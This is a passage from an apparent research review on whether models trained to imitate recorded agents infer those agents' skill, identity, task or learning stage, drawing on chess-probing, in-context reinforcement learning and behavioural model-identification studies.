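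A trained adjustment could also teach the network something new, which would make it weaker evidence of what the network had already learned. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. They trained a second network to steer the frozen one without telling it the subgoals, and it learned to switch adjustments almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal. When they trained both networks together from scratch, this pattern did not appear. In a version with a simulated four-legged robot, they applied the second network's learned adjustment for "go to blue" partway through new runs. The robot then reached the blue square 36 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

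An agent heading for blue follows a different policy from one heading for red, so inferring the subgoal narrows down the policy. If that counts as inferring the policy, the probe supports the second reading, that the network encodes the policy, and the interventions partly support the third, that it acts on this information. But in the main gridworld experiments, all the recorded agents took shortest paths to their subgoals with no added noise, so the network never had to distinguish a good agent from a bad one with the same subgoal. MemoryDT's two temperatures would have tested that ability.

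## Do models trained on many players represent who is playing?

Human chess games, unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' gridworlds, provide data from players who all want to win but differ widely in skill. Online games also come with the players' ratings, so a researcher can check what a network has inferred about a player against that player's rating.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers only to predict the next character in 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a string of moves in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger of his two networks has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and its input can hold about 92 turns. It is a behaviour-cloning model with a long context. It receives no board, ratings or return-to-go, so any information it has about a player's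 skill must come from the moves.

The network learned to play reasonably well. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting draws as half. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying games it had seen.

### Reading a player's skill from the activations

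Karvonen trained a linear probe on a chess model's activations from the middle of the game to separate players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best probe on a network of the same design with random weights.

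That baseline matters because an untrained network's activations still depend on its input. The random weights transform the characters of the game in a fixed way, and a probe can find combinations of the 512 activations that correlate with high ratings, such as traces of moves that strong players favour. The probe can therefore predict skill to some extent even if the network has learned nothing about chess. The evidence that training taught the network about skill is the 21-point difference between the two networks.

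The difference was less impressive when Karvonen tried to predict the rating itself. The average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for the untrained one. Most players in the data are rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off. The two-way test leaves these players out, so it is easier than judging skill in most of the games in the data.

The probe also can't show that the network keeps a separate estimate of skill. As with Shai and colleagues' Mess3 machine, the probe may only be decoding skill from the network's forecasts. Karvonen found that the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probe was most accurate about three quarters of the way through the network. He suggests that the network computes the position and possible moves in parallel with the player's skill, then uses the skill estimate at the end to choose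 among the moves. But the forecast should also be easiest to decode at the last layer, which could explain the skill probe's accuracy there.

### Adding and subtracting skill

To find out whether the network uses this information, Karvonen changed it. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players and took the difference:

v = mean(strong) − mean(weak)

He then added or subtracted a multiple of v at every character's activations while the network played. He tested each condition over 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, some from the normal starting position and some from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table shows the larger network's score as a percentage.

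| Starting board | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The fall from 69.6 to 11.9 is the largest change, but it is also the easiest to produce, because many changes to a network's activations would make it play worse. Karvonen kept the intervention small enough that over 98 per cent of moves stayed legal, which rules out gross damage. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the fall is specific to skill. An even better test would compare the weakened network's moves with those of real weak players, because an agent simulator should make the same kinds of mistakes as they do.

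The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 is harder to explain as damage. Karvonen argues that the random opening makes the network predict weak play. An ideal predictor would do this too, because twenty random moves are extremely unlikely from a strong player and somewhat less so from a weak one. Adding the skill direction would then cancel a mistaken inference about who is playing.

The small gain on normal boards fits this account, because there is no weak opening to cancel. Karvonen also points out that the average rating in the training games, 1,690, is above the network's own level, so it may already be playing about as well as it can. (Predicted skill isn't a strict ceiling, since some chess models have outplayed everyone in their training data.)

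Karvonen checked the explanation by running his probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it labelled 99.4 per cent of them as low skill. He expected this result, but the probe had only two possible labels and had been trained on ordinary human games, so it might label a game as low skill just because the game is unusual. The network might also play badly after a random opening because it has seen few similar positions, regardless of what it infers about the players.

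Chess allows a version of the swapped-history test, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. At the start of a game, both players can bring a knight out and put it back, which restores the board but adds four pointless moves to the history. If repeating this a few times makes the network's later moves weaker, an unfamiliar position can't be the reason. The experimenter would also need equally rare histories made of good moves, in case any unusual text weakens the network's play. If the network is inferring skill, its estimate of skill and the quality of its moves should fall together as the number of bad moves grows, and a long run of good moves should raise both again.

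Some related evidence comes from language models. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) recounts Nicholas Carlini's earlier finding that these models solve chess puzzles much better when they receive the whole game that led to the position. It adds that weak moves in the history push a model towards weaker continuations. A chess position describes the state almost completely, so the history must help in some way besides supplying missing state, though part of the benefit could come from the model's familiarity with the full-game format.

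### Does a model that plays badly still know better?

Karvonen's explanation assumes that the network still has the knowledge needed for better moves when predicting a weak player. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested a similar assumption in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at high ones. For each position, only the rating changes, so it must account for any difference in the activations.

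Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. This alone is not very surprising, because the concepts depend only on the board, which is the same at every rating. In a more informative second experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the last layer, which turns activations into moves, and retrained that layer to give the best move. Below a rating of 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they retrained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share at the lowest rating still reached 80.0 per cent.

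So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player, most of the information needed to find the best move is still in its activations. However, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept, and a layer trained for one concept mostly did worse than the original on positions where a different concept mattered. Recovering the best move therefore depends on knowing which concept matters in the position. They also amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without retraining the network. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features.

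These results make Karvonen's explanation more plausible, since adding a skill direction could bring out what the network has already learned. But Maia-2 receives the rating as input, while Karvonen's network has to infer it, so the two might handle skill differently.

### Two players with the same rating

A rating is a single number and doesn't determine most of a player's policy. Two players rated 1700 may prefer different openings, take different risks and make different mistakes. An ideal predictor would distinguish between them, but a network that inferred only their rating would make the same predictions for both.

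Even skill is hard to infer from a few moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a simple model for each of seven skill groups and a selector that chooses among them. Given the first 16 half-moves (eight by each player), the selector picked the right group at most 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing uniformly at random. Models built to predict human moves often avoid this problem by taking the players' ratings as input, as Maia-2 and the model in *Chessformer* (2026) do.

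Individual chess players are easy to recognise from enough of their games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) uses personal models of 400 players to identify who played a set of games, by finding the model that best predicts the moves. With every move from 100 games, this worked 98.3 per cent of the time. With ten games and only the moves after the first 30 half-moves, it worked 11 per cent of the time, which is still far better than guessing. The personal models also predicted their own player's blunders, so mistakes carry information about a player beyond their rating.

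Part of that fall comes from having fewer games, and part from losing the openings, which are highly revealing because many players repeat the same ones. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) separates the two effects better. Frisoni and colleagues report that, with 100 games per player and 2,844 amateur candidates, the method's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 85.3 per cent when its input left out the moves before move 15.

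Whether an opening is a shortcut depends on what we want to know. A player's openings are part of their policy because the player chooses those moves. But a model can recognise a memorised sequence without learning how the player chooses moves elsewhere. It can also recognise the typical positions an opening leads to later in the game, without using the player's choices. Identification still worked quite well without the openings, so much of a player's style must show in other ways.

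In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) extended this to 47,864 players. They use one shared network with 32 small adjustments for each layer they adapt, and give each player a "style vector" of 256 numbers that sets how to mix the adjustments. To identify an unknown player, they fit a new style vector to 100 of the player's games and find the most similar stored vector. This identified the right player 94.4 per cent of the time. The network can also use the fitted vector to generate moves in that player's style, so the vector is much closer to a representation of a policy than a rating is.

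### How little identity adds to prediction

At the top level, players are harder to tell apart. Frisoni and colleagues trained ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the games of a different grandmaster. Each copy gave higher probability to its own grandmaster's unseen games than to the others', and the advantage lasted into the endgame, so memorised openings can't account for all of it. But when they trained a separate network to recognise the grandmasters from real games, its top three choices included the right name only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for guessing.

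The personal copies didn't predict moves much better either. The average share of moves predicted correctly across the ten grandmasters rose from 46.3 to 48.3 per cent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of just over 1.9 points from adapting a model to new players using 20 games from each. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted a personal code to each of 16 champions while keeping the rest of Maia-2 fixed, and average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent.

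Sogliuzzo and colleagues could still separate all 16 players with another measure, which compares the overall distribution of board changes in two sets of games. Two samples from the same player differed by at most 0.069, while samples from different players differed by at least 0.101. But the measure uses the board before and after each move, so it can separate players by the positions they reach as well as by the moves they make there. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that changes in opening theory between eras may contribute to the differences.

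If accuracy is a fair guide to training loss, identifying the individual player would reduce the loss only slightly for a network that already has the player's rating. Training on millions of games can reward small improvements, so the network may still learn to identify players. But the small benefit is a reason not to assume that a network that estimates skill also estimates identity.

In the studies of individual style, researchers gave the models labels showing which games belonged to which player. Karvonen's network had no such labels, and he probed it only for rating. Researchers could test directly for player identity by checking whether a probe on that network's activations can tell apart many players with nearly equal ratings, with the openings excluded from the comparison.

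### Fitting a code to each episode

Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, ask whether policy identity can be recovered without labels. Their data consist of episodes, each produced by one fixed policy, and the training never reveals which episodes share a policy. They borrow an idea from image modelling, where a network can represent a picture as a function from positions to colours. Here the function goes from states to actions. The method works as follows:

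1. Every training episode gets its own code, a list of 64 adjustable numbers.
2. A shared network receives a state and a code and predicts the action. The code acts by rescaling and shifting the network's hidden units, so changing the code turns the network into a different policy.
3. Training adjusts the network and all the codes together to reduce the prediction error.
4. For a new episode, the network stays frozen and 40 steps of optimization adjust only the code, until the network reproduces the episode's actions as well as it can.

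In symbols, the last step looks for

z* = argmin_z Σₜ loss(f(sₜ, z), aₜ) + 0.0001 ‖z‖²

where f is the shared network and the final term keeps the code small. If the actions are discrete and we ignore that term, the best code is the one that maximizes the product of the probabilities of the recorded actions. This is the same product that the ideal predictor uses to weigh its candidate policies. The difference is that fitting returns one best policy instead of probabilities for all of them.

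Kang and Narasimhan compare these fitted codes with codes from history encoders, networks that read the last 16 steps and output 64 numbers directly. One encoder treats the steps as an unordered collection. Another feeds its code into the same kind of state-to-action network as the fitted method, and a third uses a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise. Kang and Narasimhan use the policy labels only after training, to test how well a linear probe can identify the policy from each kind of code.

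### Taking the shortcuts away

Every method scored 100 per cent on the public recordings of the Hopper robot. Kang and Narasimhan don't regard this as good evidence, because beginner, medium and expert policies often put the robot in different states, and the probe can use those states to tell the policies apart. The overall mix of actions can also reveal the policy.

They therefore train on one part of each policy's data and test on another part with different states or actions. For the robots, they build the test part by selecting moments at which different policies take similar actions. For racing, they hold out certain circuits, and for chess, they hold out board positions that several players share. The policies are the same in both parts, so a code that describes how a policy responds to states should still work, while one that only records the policy's usual states or actions should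 fail.

The next table shows the Hopper results for methods trained on the ordinary part and tested on the shifted part. The larger datasets have more and longer episodes. The last column is the median squared error of the predicted actions on the largest dataset.

| Source of the code | Original data | 10 times larger | 20 times larger | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, unordered history | 100% | 100% | 76% | 0.31 |
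| Encoder, same type of network as fitted codes | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0.39 |
| Encoder, diffusion | 100% | 75% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Fitted to the episode | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

In the hardest test, the fitted codes still separated the policies perfectly, but the history encoders did not. The encoder in the second row is the most useful comparison because it feeds a similar network. Predictions from its codes were about as accurate as those from the fitted codes, but the probe identified the policy from its codes only 62 per cent of the time.

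These are averages of only two training runs, and two of the encoders varied widely between runs. The advantage also nearly disappeared when Kang and Narasimhan trained on the shifted part and tested on the ordinary one, where the fitted codes scored 74 per cent and the best encoder 72. In that test, a simpler method that gives each episode the label of its nearest neighbour was at least 98.7 per cent accurate for every kind of code, so the codes evidently contained more information than a linear probe could use.

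Outside Hopper, the results were mixed. With 21 Formula One drivers and unfamiliar racing contexts, the fitted codes identified the driver 19 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the best encoder and 5 per cent for guessing. In the reverse test, every method was close to guessing. For people operating a robot arm, the paper gives two sets of averages, and the best method differs between them. In chess, the fitted codes scored well below the best history encoder in both sets, with 50 against 70 per cent in one and 35 against 49 per cent in the other.

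Kang and Narasimhan attribute the poor chess result to repeated openings, the large number of possible moves and the many positions with several nearly equal options. The amount of data may also matter. Omi and colleagues fitted each style vector to 100 games known to come from one player, whereas here each code has to come from a single episode. So the result doesn't show that fitting is the wrong approach for chess.

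### Good predictions without separate policies

The unordered-history encoder had the lowest action error in the largest Hopper test, but its codes didn't reliably separate the policies. This can happen in at least two ways. If the policies mostly act alike in the tested states, confusing them adds little error. An encoder can also predict well by continuing recent movements, as in the copycat problem, without recording anything that distinguishes the policies. The chess results are consistent with this, since even a model fitted to one player gains only a point or two.

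Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a decision transformer identifies policies, and a failed probe is equally weak evidence that it predicts poorly.

The Hopper scores don't show that decision transformers lose information about the policy in long episodes. Kang and Narasimhan's encoders are small and must compress the history into 64 numbers before predicting anything, whereas a decision transformer can attend to each earlier step every time it predicts an action. A decision transformer also usually receives a return-to-go, which none of these encoders do, and often has a window longer than 16 steps.

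The comparison also gives the two methods different amounts of evidence. A fitted code can draw on all the state-action pairs supplied from the episode, while an encoder reads only 16 steps at a time, so some of the fitted codes' advantage on long episodes may come from using more of each episode. Fitting also takes 40 rounds of optimization for each new episode, whereas a decision transformer has only a single pass with fixed weights. The fitted codes' perfect score shows that the recordings contain enough information to identify these policies, but not that a decision transformer extracts it. Testing a decision transformer on the same splits could help show whether it does.

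### Recognising a language model by how it works

The same problem now arises with AI agents that write software. A customer pays for a particular language model but usually can't see which one the provider is running. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, try to identify the model from its behaviour, using a method called LIDAR. They give the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In the second version of one task, the tests fail temporarily, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again, looks for the cause or changes the code.

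LIDAR calculates 272 features from the six runs, including how often the agent tests its work and what it does after a failure. It then compares these features with those of reference runs from known models. It identified the right model out of 24 between 91.4 and 98.9 per cent of the time, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools).

LIDAR succeeds partly because its designers choose the situations. The programming tasks, like the centre square of the small board, require decisions on which the candidates are likely to differ. A decision transformer has only the situations in the recording.

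The method excludes obvious giveaways such as model names, response times and raw file paths. Its accuracy doesn't come from actions alone, though, because it also uses some features of what the agent writes.

LIDAR is less accurate when the model might be one it has no reference for. It must then either name a known model or output "unknown", and its accuracy was about 80 per cent when known and unknown models were weighted equally. An ideal predictor has a similar weakness with policies that were not in its training data.

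Wang and colleagues also had to build separate references for each harness, since the same model can work differently with different tools and instructions. They therefore identify the behaviour of a model in a particular harness. The same complication would apply to a network trained on recordings from many such agents, which might learn to recognise the harness more easily than the model.

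## Is the model inferring a policy, inferring a task, or learning?

Suppose a recorded agent walks to the same corner of a room three times in a row. It may go there regardless of the reward. Or the reward may be in that corner, where any competent agent would go. Or the agent may be a beginner that found the reward by accident and is learning to return. A network that predicts a fourth walk to the corner could have inferred which policy the agent follows, what the task is, or how far a learner has progressed.

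Most experiments so far varied only one of these. Chess players differ in skill but all play the same game. Kobayashi and colleagues' gridworld agents had different subgoals but equal skill. In Atari replay data, we can't separate the agent from the stage of learning, because each policy comes from a stage in some learner's training.

In the earlier formula for the posterior over policies, the environment's probabilities cancelled because every agent faced the same environment. When tasks differ, they stay in:

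p(g, M | h) ∝ p(g, M) ∏ₖ p(aₖ | g, M, hₖ) P_M(rₖ, sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

Here g is the agent, M is the task and hₖ is the history up to state sₖ. The first factor in the product describes how the agent acts, and the second describes how the task responds. Because the agent's action can depend on the whole history, g can be a learner as well as a fixed policy.

### Training on whole learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on recordings of agents that were still learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many related tasks and saved everything it did, from its first random moves to its final policy. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it:

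L = −Σₙ Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where n runs over the tasks, oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behaviour cloning with a context that spans several episodes, and it has no return-to-go. To predict the learner's next move accurately, the network has to allow for the learner getting better.

Their simplest environment of this kind is Dark Room, a grid of 9 by 9 squares with a hidden goal. A test goes as follows:

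1. The experimenter picks a goal, and the network starts in the centre with an empty context. It observes only its own coordinates.
2. At each step it moves one square or stays put. It earns 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
3. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre. The goal stays where it was, and the history stays in the context.
4. The next episode begins. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

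The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, but its return rose from episode to episode until it was nearly optimal. Laskin and colleagues compared it with "expert distillation", which uses the same network and the same long context but trains only on recordings of fully trained agents. In Dark Room, the return from expert distillation stayed flat or fell. They attribute this to its training data, which contained only experts heading straight for a goal, whereas a new task requires a search first.

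The long context was also necessary. Improvement first appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. A decision transformer's context usually covers only a small part of one Atari game, during which the recorded learner hardly changes. The model could still recognise which stage the learner had reached, but it has little chance to pick up from such short stretches of data how a learner improves.

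### Would a simpler rule do?

Sceptics soon objected that the network could produce these results without having learned a learning algorithm. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals. Each new square visited without a reward rules out one of them, and a single reward identifies the goal. The network could therefore go to where the reward occurred if the context contains one, and otherwise move about like an incompetent learner.

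The objection also explains how expert distillation behaves. Expert recordings always reach the goal, so a network trained on them has no examples of what follows a failure. It may just pick a goal from its training data and keep going there, even though it gets no reward.

The second half of the simple rule is a kind of policy identification. A context full of aimless moves and no rewards probably came from a learner early in its training, so the best prediction is more aimless moves. In a new task, those moves serve as exploration. The network would then explore by imitating an early learner, without representing what it needs to find out.

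Other experiments by Laskin and colleagues limit how simple the rule can be, but they don't exclude it. One version has a hidden key and a hidden door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. Networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer didn't improve at all on new ones, while the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. The successful networks can't just have memorised all the goals, but going back to whatever was rewarded would work for keys and doors too.

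They also filled the context with recordings from different points in the source learner's training. The expert-distillation network improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the recording. The algorithm-distillation network kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the recording was better. Identifying a fixed policy can't by itself explain this, because the network would then keep playing at the recorded level. The simple rule can explain it, since better recordings are more likely to contain the goal.

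In the discussion that followed the objection, one reply was that the result should not be surprising. If a generative model can simulate agents that pursue goals, roughly simulating an agent that learns is not a large further step. Another reply raised the puzzle, for both sides, of why the network imitates poor play so badly. It was trained on each learner's whole history, yet it improved faster than the learners did. A real beginner that reaches the goal once by chance will often miss it in the next episode, because one update changes its policy only slightly.

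Participants suggested that returning to the last success may be such an easy pattern that the network overuses it. Good play is also more predictable than bad play, so any procedure that favours the network's most likely actions would make the network look more skilled. Once the context holds only good episodes, it no longer contains evidence of a beginner.

The trained network probably learns faster than its source partly because of how the source's histories were recorded. The source algorithm for Dark Room ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, which shared what they learned, and Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. Each history therefore contains only a hundredth of the experience behind the improvement it shows. A perfect imitator of such a history would look far more efficient than the algorithm that produced it, so outpacing the source is not in itself a failure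 to imitate. In another test, they kept only every tenth episode of a single agent's history, and the trained network again learned much faster than its source.

The sceptics also worried about scale. A few episodes are enough when one reward reveals the goal, but in a large, highly random environment, the evidence a learner needs would keep dropping out of the context window. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses the window's limited length by adding a second transformer that compresses older history into a few learned memory vectors.

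It is easier to test whether a network carries out its source algorithm if we can compute that algorithm's internal state. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does this with three algorithms, including Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. The trained transformers came closer than random ones to the correct internal states, updates and actions. A random transformer is a weak baseline, and the imitation of Q-learning became worse than the other two on longer runs. Still, these matches are better evidence of a learned algorithm than a rising score, because the simple rule has no such states to match.

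### Predicting the best action instead of the recorded one

Imitating the policy that produced the context is a disadvantage when that policy performs poorly. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that in-context learners of this kind tend to reproduce their source's suboptimal behaviour. It also trains the network to learn how the environment responds, since that doesn't depend on the recorded agent's efficiency.

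Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training label instead. For each training example they draw a task, a set D of recorded steps from that task, and a separate "query" state. The recorded steps can come from a random agent, an expert or anything in between. The network, which they call a decision-pretrained transformer, must predict the *optimal* action a* in the query state:

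min_θ E[ Σⱼ −log p_θ(a* | s_query, Dⱼ) ]

where Dⱼ contains the first j recorded steps. The context is now useful for what it reveals about the task, and the network gains nothing by copying a poor author.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put both methods in one framework, in which a well-trained network predicts the average label given the history. In algorithm distillation the label is the learner's own next action, so the ideal network reproduces the learner. In a decision-pretrained transformer, it averages the best actions over the tasks that are still possible:

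p(a | s, D) = Σ_M p(M | D) π*_M(a | s)

where π*_M is the optimal policy for task M. This has the same form as the ideal forecast for a mixture of agents, with tasks in place of policies.

Lee, Xie and colleagues tested their network in a Dark Room of 10 by 10 squares with episodes of 100 steps, on goals it had not seen in training. The network earned 61.5 when given recordings of a random agent that earned 1.1 on average. If the recordings contained a step onto the goal, the network took a direct path there. An algorithm-distillation network did worse with the same kind of context, because it is trained to play somewhat better than the context, not necessarily as well as possible.

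The two methods also performed differently when trained on the same histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues trained ordinary learners on 80 tasks, used their histories as contexts, and took the labels from the trained policies. The resulting network still beat algorithm distillation and did about as well as one trained on optimal labels. The choice of label therefore matters a great deal, even when the histories contain the same information about who was acting.

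A decision-pretrained transformer should not always ignore the author, though. Suppose the context shows an agent pulling arm A of a gambling machine nine times out of ten. If the agent chose its favourite arm at random, this says nothing about which arm is best. If it was an expert that knew the machine, it is strong evidence for A. Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that the author makes no difference to the ideal prediction as long as its actions depend only on what it has observed so far, and not on private knowledge of the task. The action probabilities then cancel from the formula for p(M | D) and leave only the environment's responses. With policies it was the other way round. (When the network produces the actions itself, treating them as an expert's would be an error, which the next section takes up.)

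A second network, trained on contexts that included expert play, behaved differently. It resembled a cautious rule that penalizes rarely tried arms, which is sensible if experts tend to avoid bad arms.

### What the networks compute

Lee, Xie and colleagues also proved that an ideal decision-pretrained transformer performs posterior sampling, meaning that it acts as if it drew one possible task from the posterior and took the best action for it. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks do this on simple gambling problems. In the standard version, where each arm's reward has a fixed distribution, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm should matter. They therefore sorted the same pulls by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with values close to their average, and checked whether the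 predictions changed.

The predictions changed systematically in every such test. Rebuilding the network so that it couldn't detect the order of the pulls removed the effect of sorting, but not the effect of replacing the rewards. Another version, trained to imitate the recorded histories of a posterior-sampling algorithm, also failed, although its losses closely followed the algorithm's in one set of problems. These failures show that a network can score well without doing the ideal calculation. The networks may still be close to ideal, because with 5,000 problems per test even small deviations are detectable.

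*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examines the internal workings of decision-pretrained transformers that navigate small grids and branching mazes. Each square had a random code that changed with every environment, so the network couldn't rely on familiar coordinates. One reward in the context was enough for near-maximal performance on the grids. In over 60 per cent of test runs, the network took a shortcut that the context had not shown, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy.

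Fang and Rajan propose that, on the grids, the network builds a map from the recorded steps, computes the direction from the current square to the goal, and moves that way. They could read both positions and directions from its activations. Its predictions got worse when they blocked attention to steps near the current square or the goal. It didn't need the steps in between, which a method that plans a route at decision time would need. In the mazes, the network seems to mark the path from the entrance to the reward and to go back towards the entrance when it is off that path.

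These solutions are specific to two families of tasks, and neither resembles a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. That supports the sceptics' suspicion, even though building a map from unfamiliar codes takes much more than returning to known coordinates. The recordings all came from the same kind of exploring agent, so this study did not require the network to work out which agent had produced them.

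### When every recorded agent is poor

Optimal labels are often unavailable. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, use only the recorded actions of poor agents but give the better actions more weight:

L = −Σ exp(Â(s, a) / η) log p_θ(a | s, D)

The advantage Â(s, a) estimates how much more reward action a leads to than the agent's usual behaviour in state s, and η sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. Setting all the weights to one gives plain imitation. Two more transformers estimate the advantage from the history, and they must account for both the task and the agent, because the advantage is relative to that agent's usual behaviour.

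In Dark Room, Dong and colleagues trained on recordings that earned less than 30 per cent of the optimal return. Plain imitation performed poorly on new goals. The weighted version started below algorithm distillation and a decision-pretrained transformer, but overtook both within 40 episodes. The weighted version can only amplify good actions that occur in the data, and they acknowledge that purely random recordings would probably not be enough.

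An attempt to fake the learning histories worked less well. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried a method that adds noise to the actions of one optimal policy so that it appears to be learning. In a version of Dark Room with safety costs, the resulting network failed to generalize to unfamiliar environments. So how a learner's mistakes come about may matter, as well as how many it makes.

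Models can also improve over repeated attempts while hardly using the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models their earlier attempts at programming problems together with the scores. Reversing the scores, randomizing them or leaving them out changed the improvement only slightly. In a stricter test with fixed sets of attempts, the models beat their unaided performance in 147 of 360 cases, but in only 14 of those did they do better with the true scores than with either false version. When one model was shown earlier attempts without scores, the share of its answers that repeated one of those attempts rose from 16 to 34 per cent. These models had no special training in learning from rewards, so the result doesn't carry over directly to algorithm distillation. But the same test could be run on Laskin and colleagues' networks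 by altering the rewards and leaving the movements unchanged.

### Varying the agent and the task separately

When each recorded agent has its own task, it can be impossible to infer the task from the data. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) describes two agents that each walk to a different spot and find a reward there. They may have faced two tasks with one reward each, or a single task with two rewards, and more data of this kind would not show which. The tasks can be told apart if the recordings of both include some step on which the tasks differ. When only the rewards differ, researchers can arrange this without new recordings by copying one task's recordings and filling in the rewards that another task would have given.

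Researchers who want a network to recognise tasks usually treat the influence of the agent that collected the data as a nuisance. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) warns that the network can overfit to that agent, and *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to suppress the agent's influence. Both the task and the agent matter for our question, so the experiment should vary them independently.

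Dark Room would be a convenient environment for this experiment. The experimenter could write agents that wander until they find the reward and then return to it in later episodes. Some would move along rows first and others along columns first, so they could be told apart by something other than skill. Some would make mistakes at a steady rate, while others would make fewer in each successive episode. A last group would instead ignore the reward and keep going to the same square. Every type of agent should face every goal equally often.

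The experimenter would then train two networks on these histories, one to predict the recorded action and one to predict the best action, with ties broken at random. After several complete episodes, changing one feature of the history should have different effects on the two:

| Change in the history | Trained on recorded actions | Trained on best actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves along columns first instead of rows | Changes its route | No change |
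| Reward is on a different square, and the agent returns to it | Changes its destination | Changes its destination |
| Mistakes fall from 40 to 30 to 20 per cent, instead of staying at 20 | Makes fewer mistakes | No change |
| Agent passes the reward but keeps going to a favourite square | Goes to the favourite square | Goes to the reward |

The third row distinguishes learning from recognizing a fixed skill level. Both agents make mistakes 20 per cent of the time in the last episode, but the improving one should make fewer in the next. Episodes are short and mistakes are random, so the experimenter should compare the model's forecasts with ideal ones, as in the swapped-history test.

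A network that simply returns to the last rewarded square would still pass the second row. To detect this, the experimenter could make one square give a reward four times in five and another once in five, and record learners that choose squares by average reward. When the latest reward comes from the worse square, a network following the simple rule would return there, while one that has learned to weigh its experience should go to the better square.

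## What happens when the model's own actions become evidence?

A decision transformer is trained on actions that other agents chose, but at run time its input includes its own actions. Both have the same format, so the network infers the same things from its own action as it would from another agent's. Those inferences may be wrong, depending on what is being inferred.

### The prize and the frog

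*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

This model predicts the expert as well as possible. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened a box, the model predicts a prize and is always right. Now suppose the model takes the expert's place and picks a box at random, following those even probabilities. A prize followed the choice in every recording, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is one half. This error is called self-delusion. The model treats its own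 choice as evidence about a hidden fact that the choice did not depend on.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. If the expert opened it, the correct posterior is

P(θ | a) = P(θ) P(a | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′)

which equals 1 when θ = a and 0 otherwise. If the model opened it, the correct posterior is

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

The do-operator, written do(a), means that someone set the action from outside instead of letting its usual causes produce it. To calculate with it, we cut the link from those causes to the action and keep the action's effects. If we push a barometer's needle to "storm", we learn nothing about the weather, although the same reading would normally be good evidence. The calculation requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the prize were put in the chosen box after the choice, opening a box would determine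 where the prize is.

After the model sees an outcome o, the two posteriors become

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

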